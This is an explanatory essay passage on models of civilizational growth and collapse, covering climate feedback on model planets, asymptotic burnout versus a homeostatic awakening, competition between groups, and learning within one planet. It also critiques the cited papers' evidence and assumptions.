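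The equations make the eventual decline inevitable. Nothing in the model removes carbon dioxide, and the people never change how they get their energy, so warming continues as long as anyone is alive. Savitch and colleagues chose these assumptions to find out how often a civilization would run into trouble before responding to it. They moved their model Earth to other orbits and varied its starting amount of carbon dioxide. Climate change cut growth short in a large share of these cases.

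Planets with little carbon dioxide are the most vulnerable. An approximate formula from Savitch and colleagues implies that adding 284 parts per million would warm a planet that started with 284 by almost 3 °C, but one that started with 2,840 by only about 0.4 °C. They also assume that complex animals can't live where carbon dioxide is very high, which rules out many of the less vulnerable planets.

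*Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) gives technology its own equation. Technology raises the number of people the planet can support but also helps to use up the environment. With the paper's chosen values, the environment deteriorates sharply and partly recovers, and then population, technology and the environment all level off. Other growth rates can lead to collapse. The scales are arbitrary and the equations use no data, so the model shows how growth could level off without collapse but is not evidence that it will.

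Regional histories show that growth and collapse can follow one another, though for reasons these models mostly omit. For example, a model that gives the whole planet a single population can't include a war. *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024) describes a study of farmers in the Atacama Desert over the last 2,000 years. Their numbers grew quickly in times of peace and wider cooperation, and fell in times of war and drought.

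### Burnout or a turn to stability

In the city model of Bettencourt and colleagues, growth speeds up and people must innovate at ever shorter intervals to avoid a crisis. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply this model to the whole planet. They suggest that the world may come to behave like one city because the internet lets people anywhere exchange ideas. Eventually the next crisis would arrive before people could find and spread a solution, and civilization would collapse or shrink. They call this asymptotic burnout.

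Wong and Bartlett calculate that if the urban exponent is between 1 and 2, a civilization that met every deadline could last for ever, because the intervals between innovations shrink but their sum has no limit. This is true if the population rises by the same amount between innovations. With an exponent of 1.2 and a first interval of 100 years, the next three are then 87, 80 and 76 years. But if the population rises tenfold each time, the intervals shrink much faster and add up to only about 270 years. The city model gives no reason to expect equal increases, so the danger may be greater than they suggest. Even with equal increases, a civilization that has a 1% chance of missing each deadline has a 63% chance of missing at least one of the first hundred.

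As an alternative, they propose a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization recognises its path and chooses stability over growth. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. The change would have to be complete before burnout, so if people noticed the problem 100 years ahead but took 150 years to reorganise, they would still fail.

Wong and Bartlett find small precedents in the repair of the ozone layer, the 1982 whaling moratorium, and the reduction in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. In each case, governments dealt with one danger while the world's population, trade and energy use kept growing. These are good examples of correcting a mistake, but not of giving up growth. Bhutan comes closer, since its government aims for "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output. Wong and Bartlett admit that it may be a special case, and that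 a small kingdom was at little risk of burnout anyway.

Wong and Bartlett offer their idea as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old universe. Civilizations that burned out or stopped expanding would be hard to detect. But astronomers would also find nothing if other civilizations had never existed, so finding no sign of them is not evidence for burnout. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that their idea has no evidence yet, apart from its basis in laws that seem to govern life on Earth.

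In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that a pattern among cities need not hold for the civilization that contains them. The pattern also varies among cities, since crime rises faster than population in US cities but more slowly in Indian ones, where the exponent is about 0.87. World population is also a problem for the theory, because its growth rate has fallen by more than half since the 1960s without any collective decision to stop growing. Wong and Bartlett do allow that a civilization might reach stability by accident.

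Jackson and Criado-Perez also dispute that the historical examples were collapses. Persia took over Babylon's administration, the Thai kingdoms absorbed much of Angkor's knowledge, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted nearly a thousand years longer than the western half. They conclude that civilization as a whole has never collapsed, only reorganised. That is a fair description of the past, but it is less reassuring about the future. Babylon's knowledge survived because the neighbouring Persians preserved it, and a global civilization would have no neighbours to do the same.

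A turn to stability might also end any takeoff. Wong and Bartlett ask whether discovery needs endless growth, but don't answer the question. In Jones's equation for ideas, a fixed number of researchers can keep making discoveries forever, but if φ is below 1, the percentage rate of progress keeps falling. A stable civilization could therefore learn a great deal without taking off, unless its researchers, human or machine, kept getting better at research.

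Some people hope to bring about the awakening with better forecasts. *Save 2050*, a preprint from August 2026 by Jiang Zhang of Beijing Normal University and two colleagues, proposes a worldwide system in which any person or AI program could register a prediction. Software would combine the predictions into several possible futures, which users could search for details such as the traffic in Beijing on a particular evening in 2050. The system would reward forecasters whose predictions came true.

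This is a plan, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown its central concern, that crises in AI, economic growth and the environment may arrive at about the same time. They also have to score forecasts about 2050 long before 2050, partly by comparing forecasters with one another. That could reward people for agreeing, a risk they acknowledge, and a group in which everyone agrees may stop exploring alternatives. Better forecasts might help where ignorance is the problem, but governments have had serious forecasts of global warming for decades, and emissions kept rising.

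### Competition between groups

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry think the main obstacle is competition (*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, 2024). They extend the theory that culture is taking over from genes and that selection increasingly acts on groups. A group that dug better canals or burned more coal could support more people, and it then displaced its neighbours or led them to copy it. Over many rounds, this built societies powerful enough to change the whole planet.

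People usually make rules to protect a resource only after they have learned to exploit it. They hunted whales from ships before countries signed treaties to limit whaling, and a country can't pass a clean-air law for a whole continent until it governs that continent. Waring and colleagues argue that competition has favoured such rules where a group controls the resource it protects. For example, a village that looks after its own forest tends to outlast one that doesn't. But no group controls the atmosphere, so a country that burns less coal bears the cost while its rivals share the benefit.

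Competition could produce good rules for a whole planet only if there were many planets, each with its own society. Waring and colleagues point out that "we have only one patch", which is the population-of-one problem again. The groups competing on the planet are also under pressure to exploit it, so the process that made them strong works against the cooperation they now need. In the worst case, Waring and colleagues expect shortages to lead to conflict, which would favour the most aggressive groups and make cooperation even harder.

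As evidence that selection now favours emissions, they show that countries with higher scores for health, education and income emit more carbon dioxide per person, and that companies with more revenue emit more in total. These correlations are weak support, because richer countries buy more of most things and larger companies produce more of most things, so both would appear without any selection. A high score also doesn't help a country to multiply. Britain has roughly halved the emissions from its own territory since 1990 while its economy grew, which would be surprising if such cuts put a country at a large competitive disadvantage.

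The theory fits companies better than countries. There are about 200 countries, which last around 250 years on average, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20. Selection therefore has far more opportunity to act among companies, and most have no territory whose future they need to protect. But governments can change what companies compete for. Waring and colleagues recommend carbon taxes, tariffs and "climate clubs", groups of countries that cooperate on emissions and can penalise outsiders. They want people to use peaceful competition to build cooperation, just as competition for research grants already helps produce knowledge.

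They describe their theory as new and untested, and say there isn't enough evidence to judge how realistic the path to conflict is. They also accept that managing the climate would take much less unity than becoming a single organism. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol without forming a superorganism or facing rival planets, so competition between countries doesn't make global agreements impossible.

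### Learning within one planet

Jackson and Criado-Perez object that a single civilization still contains many societies, which can learn from each other's successes and mistakes. Countries tried different measures against COVID-19 and watched the results. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, engineers in other countries made their reactors safer. On this view, differences between societies can partly make up for the lack of a second civilization.

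Waring and colleagues doubt that copying offers an escape, because groups copy harmful technologies as readily as useful rules. Coal-burning industry spread from Britain to the rest of the world this way. Copying speeds the spread of whatever each group finds worth having, and whether that helps depends on who benefits.

A country that copies a safer reactor design protects its own people, so the design can spread without a treaty. Emissions cuts spread less easily because most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each country's cuts cost it 3 units and produce 10 units of benefit, spread evenly over all ten. If every country makes the cuts, each pays 3 and gains 10, but a country that acts alone pays 3 and gains only 1. A government that studied its neighbour's cuts would therefore find that copying them would leave it worse off.

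Invention can change this calculation. If the cost of the cuts falls from 3 to below 1, each country gains by making them even if no other does, and the cuts can spread by ordinary copying. Something like this happened with solar panels, whose price fell by about 90% in the 2010s after Germany subsidised buyers and Chinese firms expanded production. Many countries then installed them because they were cheap. Substitutes for CFCs also made it easier for governments to protect the ozone layer. Shared learning can therefore solve some problems that seem to need worldwide self-restraint, provided the inventions arrive in time.

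A civilization confined to one planet can't use the lessons of a global disaster the way it uses those of a local one. Engineers could learn from Chernobyl because the accident destroyed one reactor and left hundreds of others running. After a large nuclear war, the survivors might understand well what had gone wrong, but there would be no undamaged society elsewhere to use the lesson or help them rebuild.
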